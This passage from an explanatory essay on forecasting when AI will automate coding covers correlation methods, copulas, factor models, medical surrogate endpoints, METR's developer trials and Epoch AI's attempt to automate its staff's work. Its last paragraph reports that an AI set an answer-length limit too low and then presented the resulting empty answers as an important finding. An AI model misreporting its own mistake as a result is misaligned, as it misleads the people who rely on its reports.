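The rank correlation is 0 before the reordering and −0.5 after it, and the five requirements are the same five numbers.

Reordering the draws is useful when a modeller has carefully spaced them. Latin hypercube sampling, for example, cuts each distribution into slices of equal probability and takes one value from each, which covers the range with fewer runs. Reordering preserves this spacing, whereas adding correlated quantities together would spoil it. Reordering also works for an input that has no formula. Lifland and Jurkovic's time-horizon gap comes from a separate small simulation, and a modeller could correlate its output with the other gaps by reordering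 it. The drawback is that the computer has to generate the runs as a batch.

With few runs, the simulated correlation differs slightly from the target. Iman and Conover aimed for a rank correlation of 0.75 and got an average of 0.724 with 15 runs and 0.743 with 100. In their nuclear waste application, which had 15 inputs and 100 runs, the largest error among the 105 pairs of inputs was 0.036.

Their 1980 version filled the reference table by mixing columns of whole numbers. They later switched to percentiles of the bell curve. Vose Software's *Rank order correlation and correlation matrices* explains that they did so because plain ranks gave scatter plots that were pinched in the middle and fanned out at both ends. The bell-curve scores give a result close to that of a Gaussian copula.

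### Aiming for an ordinary correlation

NORTA, short for "normal to anything", also turns draws from correlated bell curves into percentiles and then into inputs. But the user specifies the ordinary correlation between the finished inputs, and the computer has to calculate the bell-curve correlation that produces it.

For two lognormal inputs, a formula gives the correlation that the underlying bell curves need. To give Lifland's codebase and feedback gaps an ordinary correlation of 0.7, for example, the bell curves need a correlation of 0.86. Most other pairs require a search for the right value. In *Modeling and Simulating Random Vectors with Given Marginals and Covariance Structure*, Lassiter considered simulating the result at five trial values and fitting a quadratic curve, but the true relationship might not be quadratic. The final version instead runs increasingly precise simulations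 around the target until the answer is narrowed down enough.

NORTA suits modellers who have measured an ordinary correlation in past data and want to reproduce it. Timeline modellers have no past arrivals of the target to measure, so they have little reason to prefer NORTA. With inputs as skewed as the horizon requirement, its search will often have no solution. Aiming for an ordinary correlation can also worsen the rank correlation, as happened with highly skewed inputs when Henke repeated the Iman–Conover steps to get closer to a target ordinary correlation.

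### Correlations that cannot coexist

With more than two inputs, the modeller has to fill in a whole matrix of correlations, and some matrices are impossible. Consider three beliefs a forecaster might hold about the doubling time ($D$), the feedback gap ($G$) and the horizon requirement ($H$):

- Slow doublings go with a long feedback gap, because abilities are hard to train in general. The correlation is 0.7.
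- A long feedback gap goes with a high requirement, because an AI that needs constant feedback has to do very well on tests before it can do real work. The correlation is 0.7.
- Fast doublings go with a high requirement, because companies are training on checkable tasks. The correlation between $D$ and $H$ is −0.5.

Each is defensible, but they can't all be true. Scale the three bell-curve values to have a variance of 1 and consider $D - G + H$. Its variance would be

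$$3 - 2(0.7) - 2(0.7) + 2(-0.5) = -0.8$$

and no quantity has a negative variance. A correlation matrix $R$ is valid only if it is *positive semidefinite*, which means that $w^{\mathsf T} R\, w \ge 0$ for every list of weights $w$, or that every weighted sum of the inputs has a variance of at least zero. With the first two correlations at 0.7, the third has to be between −0.02 and 1.

The same rule limits how negative the correlations among many inputs can be. If six gaps each have variance 1 and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their sum is $6 + 30\rho$. A variance can't be negative, so $\rho$ can't be below −0.2.

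A valid matrix of rank correlations can also become invalid when it is converted. Lewandowski warns in *High Dimensional Dependence* that this happens to a large share of valid matrices. For example, rank correlations of 0.7, 0.7 and 0 form a valid matrix. The conversion raises each 0.7 to 0.717 but leaves the 0 unchanged, and the third correlation would now have to be at least 0.03 for the matrix to be valid.

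Software can repair an invalid matrix by finding the nearest valid one. For the forecaster above, the least-squares repair changes 0.7, 0.7 and −0.5 to 0.56, 0.56 and −0.37. This weakens all three beliefs, even though there is no reason to think all three were wrong. It also leaves the matrix on the edge of validity, where any two of the bell-curve values determine the third exactly. Clemen and Reilly warn that matrices near this edge can make a forecast look deceptively narrow. It would be better to ask the forecaster which belief to revise.

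Small mistakes in a valid matrix may be less serious. In the airline example, Clemen and Reilly raised and lowered the four nonzero correlations by 0.25 in every combination. Five of the 81 resulting matrices were impossible, and half of the others gave a standard deviation within 13% of the original.

### What one coefficient leaves open

A correlation averages over the whole range of both inputs, while the chance of a very early date depends on one corner of it. *Tail dependence* measures what happens in the corners. In the lower tail it is

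$$\lambda_L = \lim_{q \to 0} P\big(u_2 \le q \mid u_1 \le q\big)$$

the chance that one input is extremely low given that the other is, as "extremely" gets more and more demanding. The upper tail has a matching definition.

For a Gaussian copula, $\lambda_L$ is zero unless the correlation is exactly 1. At any lower correlation, even a strong one, sufficiently extreme values of the two gaps occur almost independently.

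The t copula behaves differently. The computer draws the same correlated bell-curve values, but it then divides all the values in a run by one shared random number. When that number is close to zero, every input in the run becomes extreme at once. The tail dependence is the same at both ends:

$$\lambda = 2\,F_{t,\nu+1}\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{(\nu+1)(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}}\right)$$

$F_{t,\nu+1}$ is the cumulative distribution function of Student's t distribution with $\nu+1$ degrees of freedom. The modeller chooses $\nu$, and a lower value gives stronger tail dependence. At a correlation of 0.7, $\lambda$ is 0.39 for $\nu = 4$ and about 0.04 for $\nu = 25$. As $\nu$ grows, the t copula approaches the Gaussian copula. Even at a correlation of zero, $\lambda$ is 0.08 for $\nu = 4$, so zero correlation in a t copula does not mean independence.

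Some copulas have different tail dependence at the two ends. The Clayton copula, $(u^{-\theta} + v^{-\theta} - 1)^{-1/\theta}$, has it only at the low end. The table compares pairs of gaps joined by Gaussian, t and Clayton copulas, each with a Kendall's tau of 0.49, against a baseline of independent gaps. Each entry is the chance that the second gap is as extreme as the first, in the same direction.

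| First gap is in its | Independent | Gaussian | t, $\nu = 4$ | Clayton |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| shortest 10% | 10% | 47% | 52% | 70% |
| shortest 1% | 1% | 27% | 43% | 70% |
| shortest 0.1% | 0.1% | 16% | 40% | 70% |
| longest 10% | 10% | 47% | 52% | 25% |
| longest 1% | 1% | 27% | 43% | 3% |

The Gaussian and t copulas give nearly the same results at the 10% level, so either works for an 80% interval. In rarer runs, the t copula puts both gaps in their shortest 1% about 1.6 times as often as the Gaussian does, and in their shortest 0.1% about 2.5 times as often. It raises the chance that both gaps are extremely long by just as much, so very early and very late dates both become more likely.

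The results from the two copulas diverge sooner when there are more gaps. For the six gaps from the previous section, with AI 2027's correlation of 0.7, the chance that all six are below their medians is about 22% under the Gaussian copula and 23% under the Clayton. But the chance that all six are in their shortest tenth, which means crossing them in 4.3 months or less, is 1.4% under the Gaussian and 4% under the Clayton.

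The right copula depends on what an extreme run would look like. A new training method that helped with everything would make all the gaps short together, while a single hard obstacle would be enough to make the total long. Something like the Clayton copula suits a forecaster who expects this pattern. If a war or a collapse in investment is the most likely cause of a very late date, the long gaps should occur together too, and the t copula fits better. Forecasters can't use data to settle the choice, because nobody has crossed the gaps yet.

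A correlation coefficient can also be zero when two inputs are dependent. Clemen and Reilly note that pairwise rank correlations can't represent a U-shaped relationship. Similarly, for the forecaster in the previous section who gave equal weight to correlations of +0.5 and −0.5, the overall rank correlation between doubling time and requirement is zero, but extreme values of the two still occur together more often than they would if the inputs were independent, sometimes in the same direction and sometimes in opposite directions.

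### Vines for many inputs

The AI Futures Model has 33 input parameters, which form 528 pairs. A single Gaussian or t copula can give each pair its own correlation, but it has to use the same type of dependence for all of them, and the correlations must together form a valid matrix. A Clayton copula is more restrictive because it gives every pair the same strength of dependence.

A vine copula builds the joint distribution from pairs of inputs. For the three inputs above, the modeller could use one copula for $D$ and $G$, another for $G$ and $H$, and a third for $D$ and $H$ *given* $G$. The third describes any remaining connection between doubling time and requirement among runs with the same feedback gap. Each pair can have its own type of copula, such as a Clayton for one and a Gaussian for another. Lewandowski points out that the modeller can set the rank correlation in each copula anywhere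 from −1 to 1 and always get a valid joint distribution.

This gives the forecaster with three incompatible beliefs a way out. Perhaps the belief about checkable tasks was really about AIs with equally long feedback gaps: among those, faster growth on the tests goes with a higher requirement. If so, the −0.5 belongs in the third copula. With Gaussian copulas throughout, the overall correlation between $D$ and $H$ is then

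$$0.7 \times 0.7 + (-0.5)\sqrt{(1-0.7^2)(1-0.7^2)} = 0.49 - 0.255 = 0.235$$

The forecaster keeps all three beliefs, but slow doublings are now correlated with high requirements overall. Evidence of faster doublings will therefore lower the expected requirement in this model, unless the modeller also adds evidence about the feedback gap.

A full vine needs as many coefficients as a correlation matrix, and most of them are conditional, which makes them harder to think about. Modellers can save effort by assuming that inputs are related only through directly linked pairs. That leaves a *dependence tree*, which needs only 6 coefficients for AI 2027's seven gaps instead of 21. The correlations between gaps that aren't directly linked then depend heavily on the tree's shape. If the seven gaps form a chain with a correlation of 0.7 at each link, the first and last have a correlation of only 0.12.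 If one gap is instead linked directly to all the others, again with a correlation of 0.7 at each link, any two of the others have a correlation of 0.49.

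## Can the dependence be derived from a shared cause?

Every method in the previous section needs someone to supply a coefficient. A forecaster can instead model whatever makes the metric and the target move together, and calculate the correlation from that. For example, if time horizons and the automation of coding both depend on general AI capability, the forecaster can derive their correlation by specifying how strongly each depends on it.

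### A model with one factor

Let $g$ be general capability, $x$ the metric and $y$ the ability that the target requires, all scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A one-factor model assumes that

$$x = a\,g + \sqrt{1-a^2}\;e_x, \qquad y = b\,g + \sqrt{1-b^2}\;e_y$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ are *loadings*. The terms $e_x$ and $e_y$ stand for everything else that affects one quantity, and they are independent of $g$ and of each other. For example, $e_x$ might include training aimed at test-like tasks. Since $x$ and $y$ have only $g$ in common, their correlation is the product of the loadings. With loadings of 0.9 and 0.7, it is

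$$\rho = ab = 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$$

A one-factor model of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters needs 33 loadings instead of 528 correlations, and the resulting matrix is always valid. A one-factor model with every loading set to √0.7, or about 0.84, would give AI 2027's correlation of 0.7 between every pair of gaps.

The model also treats different kinds of news differently:

| News | Rise in metric | Expected rise in target ability | Pass-through |
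| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $g$ is one standard deviation higher | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| $e_x$ is one standard deviation higher | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| $x$ is one standard deviation higher, for unknown reasons | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The last pass-through is an average of the other two, weighted by how much of the metric's variance comes from $g$ (81%) and from $e_x$ (19%). Having separate pass-throughs addresses the common-cause objection in section 2, because an argument about planning skills can move the forecast a lot while one about definitions moves it very little, as long as the forecaster can tell which term each argument is about.

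The loadings are no easier to know than the correlation, though. With three observed metrics, a forecaster can solve for them, because each correlation is a product of two loadings:

$$a_1^2 = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}$$

If all three correlations between the metrics are 0.73, each metric's loading is 0.85. But nobody has data on the target, so its loading, $b$, remains a guess. Collecting more metrics doesn't help much. If $b$ is 0.7, the average of five metrics with loadings of 0.9 would have a correlation of 0.98 with the shared cause, $g$, but only 0.68 with the target. The correlation with the target can't exceed $b$, however many metrics are averaged.

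### Screening off

A *Bayesian network* represents the same idea as a diagram. Each uncertain quantity is a node, each direct influence is an arrow, and each node has a probability distribution that depends only on the nodes with arrows pointing to it. The one-factor model has two arrows:

time horizon ← general capability → automation of coding

The joint distribution is then

$$P(g,x,y) = P(g)\,P(x \mid g)\,P(y \mid g)$$

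Suppose that general capability on some future date is equally likely to be high or low, with these consequences:

| General capability | Chance of a one-month horizon | Chance that AI has automated coding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 90% | 60% |
| Low | 20% | 10% |

The chance of automation is initially 35%. If the forecaster learns that AI has reached a one-month horizon, the chance that capability is high rises from 50% to 0.45/0.55, or 82%, and the chance of automation rises to 51%. But if the forecaster already knows that capability is high, the chance of automation is 60% both before and after they learn about the horizon. General capability *screens off* the horizon from automation, meaning that once capability is known, the horizon provides no further information about automation.

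The forecaster can also add causes of capability, such as a chip shortage, without having to choose a correlation between the shortage and automation. If a shortage cuts the chance of high capability from 50% to 30%, the chance of a one-month horizon falls from 55% to 41%, and the chance of automation falls from 35% to 25%.

General capability doesn't fully screen off the metric from the target if the two have some other connection. Companies might train especially hard on coding, which would help with both METR's tasks and real engineering even at a fixed level of general capability. A second factor with loadings of 0.3 and 0.5 would add 0.15 to the correlation, raising it from 0.63 to 0.78. If the companies' effort on checkable tasks reduced their effort on messier work, the second factor's loadings would have opposite signs and the correlation would fall below 0.63.

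### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the AI Futures Project uses to relate revenue to capability, is an attempt to measure something like $g$. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that the score of an AI $m$ on a benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

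where $C_m$ is the AI's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores rise with capability. This is the same S-curve that METR fits to get a time horizon, except that the difficulty comes from the scores and not from how long people take. The index can therefore combine many benchmarks, but as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the resulting number is harder to interpret than a time horizon.

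The researchers fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 AIs on 38 benchmarks. Most AIs have scores on only some of the benchmarks, but there is enough overlap to put them all on one scale. The scale's zero point and units are arbitrary. On Epoch AI's public scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

Time horizons play no part in the fit, so it is informative that the index predicts them well. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the AIs that METR had measured, and tested it on the rest. The $R^2$, the share of the variance that the line explains, was 0.85. The median for single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Their formula for the horizon, in minutes, is

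$$h = e^{\,3.69\,C_m - 4.58}$$

GPT-5 has a $C_m$ of 2.65, for which the formula gives three hours, compared with the little over two hours that METR measured. Each doubling of the horizon takes 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 points on the public scale. (Epoch AI's own rule of thumb, from when it launched the index, is 5 points.)

An $R^2$ of 0.85 is a correlation of 0.92, so 0.9 looks like a reasonable guess for the loading of time horizons. There is also some evidence that capability and time horizons depart from their trends together. Ho and colleagues found that growth in capability sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024, and in METR's data the doubling time of horizons appears to have fallen from seven months to four in the same year. This is only one episode, though, and Ho and colleagues' method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.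 Better training on checkable tasks, which make up most of both measures, could also explain why both sped up.

### How much of the factor is just time?

Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that correlations tend to be higher when the AIs come from a wide range of dates. METR's horizons go back to GPT-2 XL in 2019, and AIs released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. A common factor calculated from such data might reflect little more than release date. Section 1 describes the same problem with two steadily rising series.

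*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tested this on a leaderboard from July 2026, using the 96 AI configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of that factor's variation. After he removed the trend over time from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. The drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval that includes zero, but a large common factor remained.

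Model size can create the same appearance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that ordinary factor models of benchmark scores tend to produce a dominant factor that is mostly a proxy for size. Kearns's alternative resembles a Bayesian network in which size influences several capabilities, which determine the scores with some measurement error. It predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the scaling-law model he tested it against. Zhu reports that adjusting for size in Kearns's data lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. If all the tests had the same loading, that loading would fall from 0.80 to 0.69.

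Whether a forecaster should make such an adjustment depends on the news. If AI companies get more compute and train larger AIs, the benefits of size are part of what the forecaster wants to predict, so the unadjusted loadings are more relevant. The adjusted ones are better for news that this year's AIs beat the trend on METR's tasks. (Even so, removing the trend also removes real progress, as Zhu acknowledges.)

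A single factor also misses some of what benchmarks have in common. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that tests whether AIs can tell where a photo was taken, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Zhu predicted each of four benchmarks of paid professional or agentic work from the other eleven benchmarks. The plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors lost this advantage with prediction methods based on decision trees, although these methods were less accurate overall. A single index therefore seems good enough for a first estimate, at least when the target is another benchmark.

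### Forecasting in two steps

Forecasters can also use a latent capability as an intermediate step, first predicting capability from the date or from compute, then predicting performance from capability. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with predicting performance directly.

The two-step methods predict capability with a straight line, then convert it into a score with an S-curve. They measure capability by either the first principal component of benchmark scores, which is the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between AIs as possible, or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two AIs and choose the better one. The direct methods use an S-curve to predict the score from the date or the compute.

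The researchers tested all six methods on 38 AIs and six benchmarks. They sorted the AIs by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. These are the typical errors in percentage points (root mean square) for the best AIs of their time:

| Method | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
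| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Three of the four two-step methods beat the direct method with the same starting point. The best cut the error by about a third. But going from compute to Elo made the error much larger, so an intermediate step can add more noise than it removes. Few frontier AIs were available to test on, and some test windows were only two months long, so these results are weak evidence of how well the methods forecast several years ahead.

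Using two steps helps because the second can use data from all AIs, not only the few at the frontier. This assumes that capability screens off the release date, meaning that an old AI and a new one with the same Elo rating should get the same benchmark score. New training methods could break this assumption. Pimpale and colleagues warn that their forecasts might be too conservative because almost all of their data came from before AIs learned to reason at length. They predicted that AI would match the expert baseline on RE-Bench, the starting point of AI 2027's benchmark method, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

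More recent work suggests how quickly such predictions become inaccurate. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) predicts the scientific capabilities of AIs from early 2026 by comparing them with older reference AIs. The error was 0.25 with references from late 2025, 0.47 with references from early 2025 and 10.39 with references from 2023. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) return to the direct approach, using about 7,000 versions of AIs to estimate the best score that developers can expect to reach with a given amount of training compute. They also study whether that relationship changes over time.

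*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a public post by a statistical consultant, tried to predict a time horizon before METR measured it. Anthropic publishes its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. The post fitted a line from this index to METR's 50% horizons with an $R^2$ above 0.99. The corresponding line for 80% horizons predicted 5.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR then measured 3 hours and 6 minutes, which is 0.8 doublings lower.

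This might not be a fair test, since METR had evaluated an early version and the prediction was for the version Anthropic launched. The follow-up, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, cites UK government tests in which the launch version was substantially better at some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic had also recalculated its index with 11 evaluations instead of 25, which alone lowered the prediction to 4.6 hours. The near-perfect fit to past AIs did not show that the choice of benchmarks could matter that much.

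### Compute as the shared cause

Capability has causes of its own, and forecasters can observe some of them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive the growth of time horizons from the growth of compute. They make two assumptions:

$$h = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, $C$ is training compute, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $E$ is the compute companies use for experiments. In the first equation, the horizon is some function of effective compute. The second has the same form as Kwa's equation for software progress, but without the labour term.

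Dividing the second equation by $A$ shows that the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. If experiments grow at a steady rate, this ratio settles down, and algorithms then grow $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as experiments. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, then

$$\text{growth of } h = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) \times \text{growth of compute}$$

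where $\gamma$ is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more training compute. Both growth rates were roughly constant from 2019 to 2025, so $\gamma$ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons.

OpenAI expected its compute to grow more slowly from about 2028. With those projections, the model's predicted date for a one-month horizon at 50% success moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Longer horizons are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

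To check whether $\gamma$ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared AIs of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each AI had used its training compute. They estimated $\gamma$ at 0.454, which means that ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. But the curves levelled off somewhat for the largest AIs. Allowing for this lengthened the projected delays, from two years to seven for a one-week horizon.

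The weakest assumption is probably that research labour is not a bottleneck. The researchers recognise that this rules out a rapid acceleration in which AI improves its own software without more compute. Adding human researchers changes little, since halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%. But AI labour grows much faster than a human workforce, and METR's assessment that AI might already be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic suggests that AI labour matters. The acceleration of 2024 is another problem, because if horizons began doubling in four months instead of seven without a matching increase in compute growth, horizon growth is not strictly proportional to compute growth.

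The model has no target beyond the time horizon. A forecaster can add one, and the correlation between the two waiting times then follows from uncertainty about compute. Suppose the metric needs a distance $D_M$ in the logarithm of effective compute to reach its threshold, the target needs $D_T$, and effective compute grows at rate $r$. The waiting times are $D_M/r$ and $D_T/r$. If $D_M$, $D_T$ and $r$ are independent, and their logarithms have standard deviations $s_M$, $s_T$ and $s_r$, the correlation between the logarithms of the waiting times is

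$$\rho = \frac{s_r}{\sqrt{s_M^2+s_r^2}} \times \frac{s_r}{\sqrt{s_T^2+s_r^2}}$$

The correlation is again a product of two loadings. With illustrative values of 0.3 for $s_M$, 0.6 for $s_T$ and 0.4 for $s_r$, the loadings are 0.80 and 0.55 and the correlation is 0.44. If the forecaster learned exactly how fast effective compute would grow, $s_r$ would be zero and so would the correlation. Any further dependence would have to come from a link between the two distances, for example because general skills shorten both. Compute therefore explains part of the dependence, but the commenter and the AI Futures Project disagreed about the rest.

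### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem. A cancer trial that measures how long patients live can take more than a decade, so researchers often measure a *surrogate endpoint* instead, such as whether a tumour shrinks. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) cite estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use a surrogate endpoint as their primary outcome, depending on the field and the definition.

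In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis, states them as four tests:

1. The treatment improves the real outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the outcome are correlated.
4. After adjusting for the surrogate, the treatment has no significant effect on the outcome.

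The fourth test is whether the treatment and the outcome are independent once the surrogate is known. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains that this test is hard to apply, partly because a single trial usually has too few patients. After adjusting for the surrogate, the treatment's effect on the outcome can stop being significant just because the trial is small.

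*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that Prentice's criteria don't account for common causes, and that adjusting for a surrogate is different from controlling it in an experiment. Suppose healthier patients do better on both the surrogate and survival. A patient who does well on the surrogate without the drug is then probably healthier than one who needed the drug to do equally well, so comparing their survival is misleading. Similarly, if two AIs have the same time horizon but only one was trained intensively on tasks like those in the test, the other is probably the more capable engineer.

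For these reasons, researchers now prefer to compare whole trials. As *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* describes, they plot each treatment's effect on the surrogate against its effect on the real outcome, with one point per trial, and fit a line. The slope is the medical counterpart of the pass-through, and the *trial-level* $R^2$ measures how reliably one effect predicts the other.

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) compares two surrogates in breast cancer. The first is a pathological complete response, meaning that a pathologist finds no remaining cancer in the tissue that surgeons remove after drug treatment. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had less than half the rate of relapse, death and similar events. But the trial-level $R^2$ was only 0.03, so knowing how much a treatment raised the response rate was almost no help in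 predicting how much it reduced those events. The second surrogate, survival without the disease returning, had a correlation of 0.90 with overall survival among individual patients and a trial-level $R^2$ of 0.85, based on 8 trials with 21,480 patients.

Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a surrogate can correlate with an outcome and still mislead. A treatment may affect survival without acting through the surrogate, for example through side effects. A common cause, such as the stage of the cancer, may produce the correlation. Doctors may also give more aggressive treatment to patients with a poor surrogate response, which narrows the difference in survival.

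Each has a plausible counterpart in AI. Training that lengthens time horizons might make AIs less reliable in ways that METR's tasks don't detect. General capability can make horizons and engineering ability correlate across AIs even if a particular training method improves only horizons. In the one-factor model, methods that act only on $e_x$ would produce a trial-level $R^2$ of zero, while the correlation between AIs would still be 0.63. Companies also use test results to decide which weaknesses to work on next.

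A trial-level analysis needs many trials in which researchers measured both outcomes. A single trial gives only one point, which isn't enough to estimate a slope, and it may not even show whether the surrogate works. In *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, simulated cancer screening trials detected an effect on the surrogate 76% of the time but an effect on deaths only 37% of the time. Valid surrogates will therefore often seem to fail in individual trials. Similarly, one AI with a long horizon and disappointing results at work would not prove that horizons are useless.

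Even a dozen trials leave a lot of uncertainty. Germany's health technology institute wants the lower confidence limit of the trial-level correlation to be above 0.85, according to *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis*. Buyse and colleagues' successful example, disease-free survival, would narrowly miss this standard because the 95% interval for its $R^2$ starts at 0.67, which is a correlation of 0.82. In unclear cases, the institute asks how large an effect on the surrogate has to be before it implies any effect on the outcome.

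Timeline forecasters are in a much weaker position. Their equivalent of a trial would be a change in training methods with measured effects on both the time horizon and the target. They have no such data because no company has reached the target, although partial automation could provide some for an intermediate outcome. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* ranks the evidence for a surrogate in three levels: a plausible mechanism, a correlation among individuals, and agreement between effects across randomised trials. Time horizons have a plausible mechanism, and some evidence of correlation if other benchmarks stand in for the target.

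A link between effects can also weaken after researchers have established it. In advanced colorectal cancer, the trial-level $R^2$ between time to progression and survival was 0.98 across ten early trials. Buyse and colleagues report that a later analysis of 22 trials found an $R^2$ of 0.46. They suggest one reason may be that patients could take new drugs after their cancer had progressed.

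## Can the dependence be estimated from data?

No company has fully automated its coding, so forecasters have no cases in which they know both the metric and the target. They can only compare the metric with a stand-in, such as how much faster developers work with AI, and they still have to guess how the stand-in relates to the target. They probably can't test the whole chain from metric to target on past data either. Kwa wanted to backtest his model on the years before 2026, but in his note for METR he calls this probably infeasible because AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

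### Trials with developers

METR has run two randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers. Developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The best AIs of the time could complete 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real open-source issues, without any help. A forecaster using that score to predict the trial's result would probably have wrongly expected AI to speed developers up.

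The second trial, which METR (2026) started in August 2025, had 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers this very weak evidence of how much had changed, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks for fear of having to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the trial found.

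The intervals are a problem even without the bias. Taking 19% more time multiplies output per hour by 0.84, and taking 18% less multiplies it by 1.22, so output per hour with AI rose by a factor of 1.45 between the trials. If these are 95% intervals with independent errors, that factor could be anywhere from 1.05 to 2.0. The trials were about eight months apart, long enough for two doublings of the time horizon at four months each, so each doubling could have added anywhere from 2% to 41% to developers' output per hour.

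The bias also gets worse as AI improves, because better AI makes more developers refuse to work without it. Repeating the trial every year would therefore understate how fast uplift grows, and uplift would appear to rise less with time horizon than it actually does.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

METR (2026) directly studied the difference between passing a test and doing the job. It had four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written code changes, without telling them who or what had written each one. Five AIs, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the changes, which addressed 95 issues. METR asked whether the maintainers would merge (accept into the project) the changes that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

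Maintainers can be strict, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each AI's merge rate by 0.68 to allow for this, and the adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, some for poor style, some for breaking other code, and some for not fixing the problem.

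For a forecaster, the gap itself matters less than whether it is growing. A constant gap means a higher requirement, while a growing one means that some of the progress on the benchmark never reaches real projects. METR found that merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the result depends a lot on how the comparison is made:

| Comparison | How much more slowly merge rates rose (points a year) | Standard error |
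| --- | --- | --- |
| All five AIs, adjusted for the 68% | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five AIs, unadjusted | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Only AIs that led the field at release | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Only issues from Sphinx | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| Only issues from scikit-learn | −12.1 | 10.0 |

The unadjusted figure is clearly different from zero, but the adjusted figure is not quite, even though both come from the same reviews. Dividing the merge rates by 0.68 makes them larger, so they also rise faster. On scikit-learn, the gap appears to be shrinking.

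METR calls its evidence on the trend suggestive at best, and warns against reading the gap as a limit on what AIs can do. Each AI had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after a review. Better prompting might fix many of the style problems.

### Frontier AIs at real work

Epoch AI has tried to automate its staff's work. In the October 2026 round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, six AIs attempted 11 tasks based on the group's normal work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to employees. Every piece of work would still have needed revision or been rejected.

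Most of the failures were errors of judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the AIs it was testing. Hong and colleagues caution that meeting 65% of the criteria doesn't mean the AIs are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met the easy ones.

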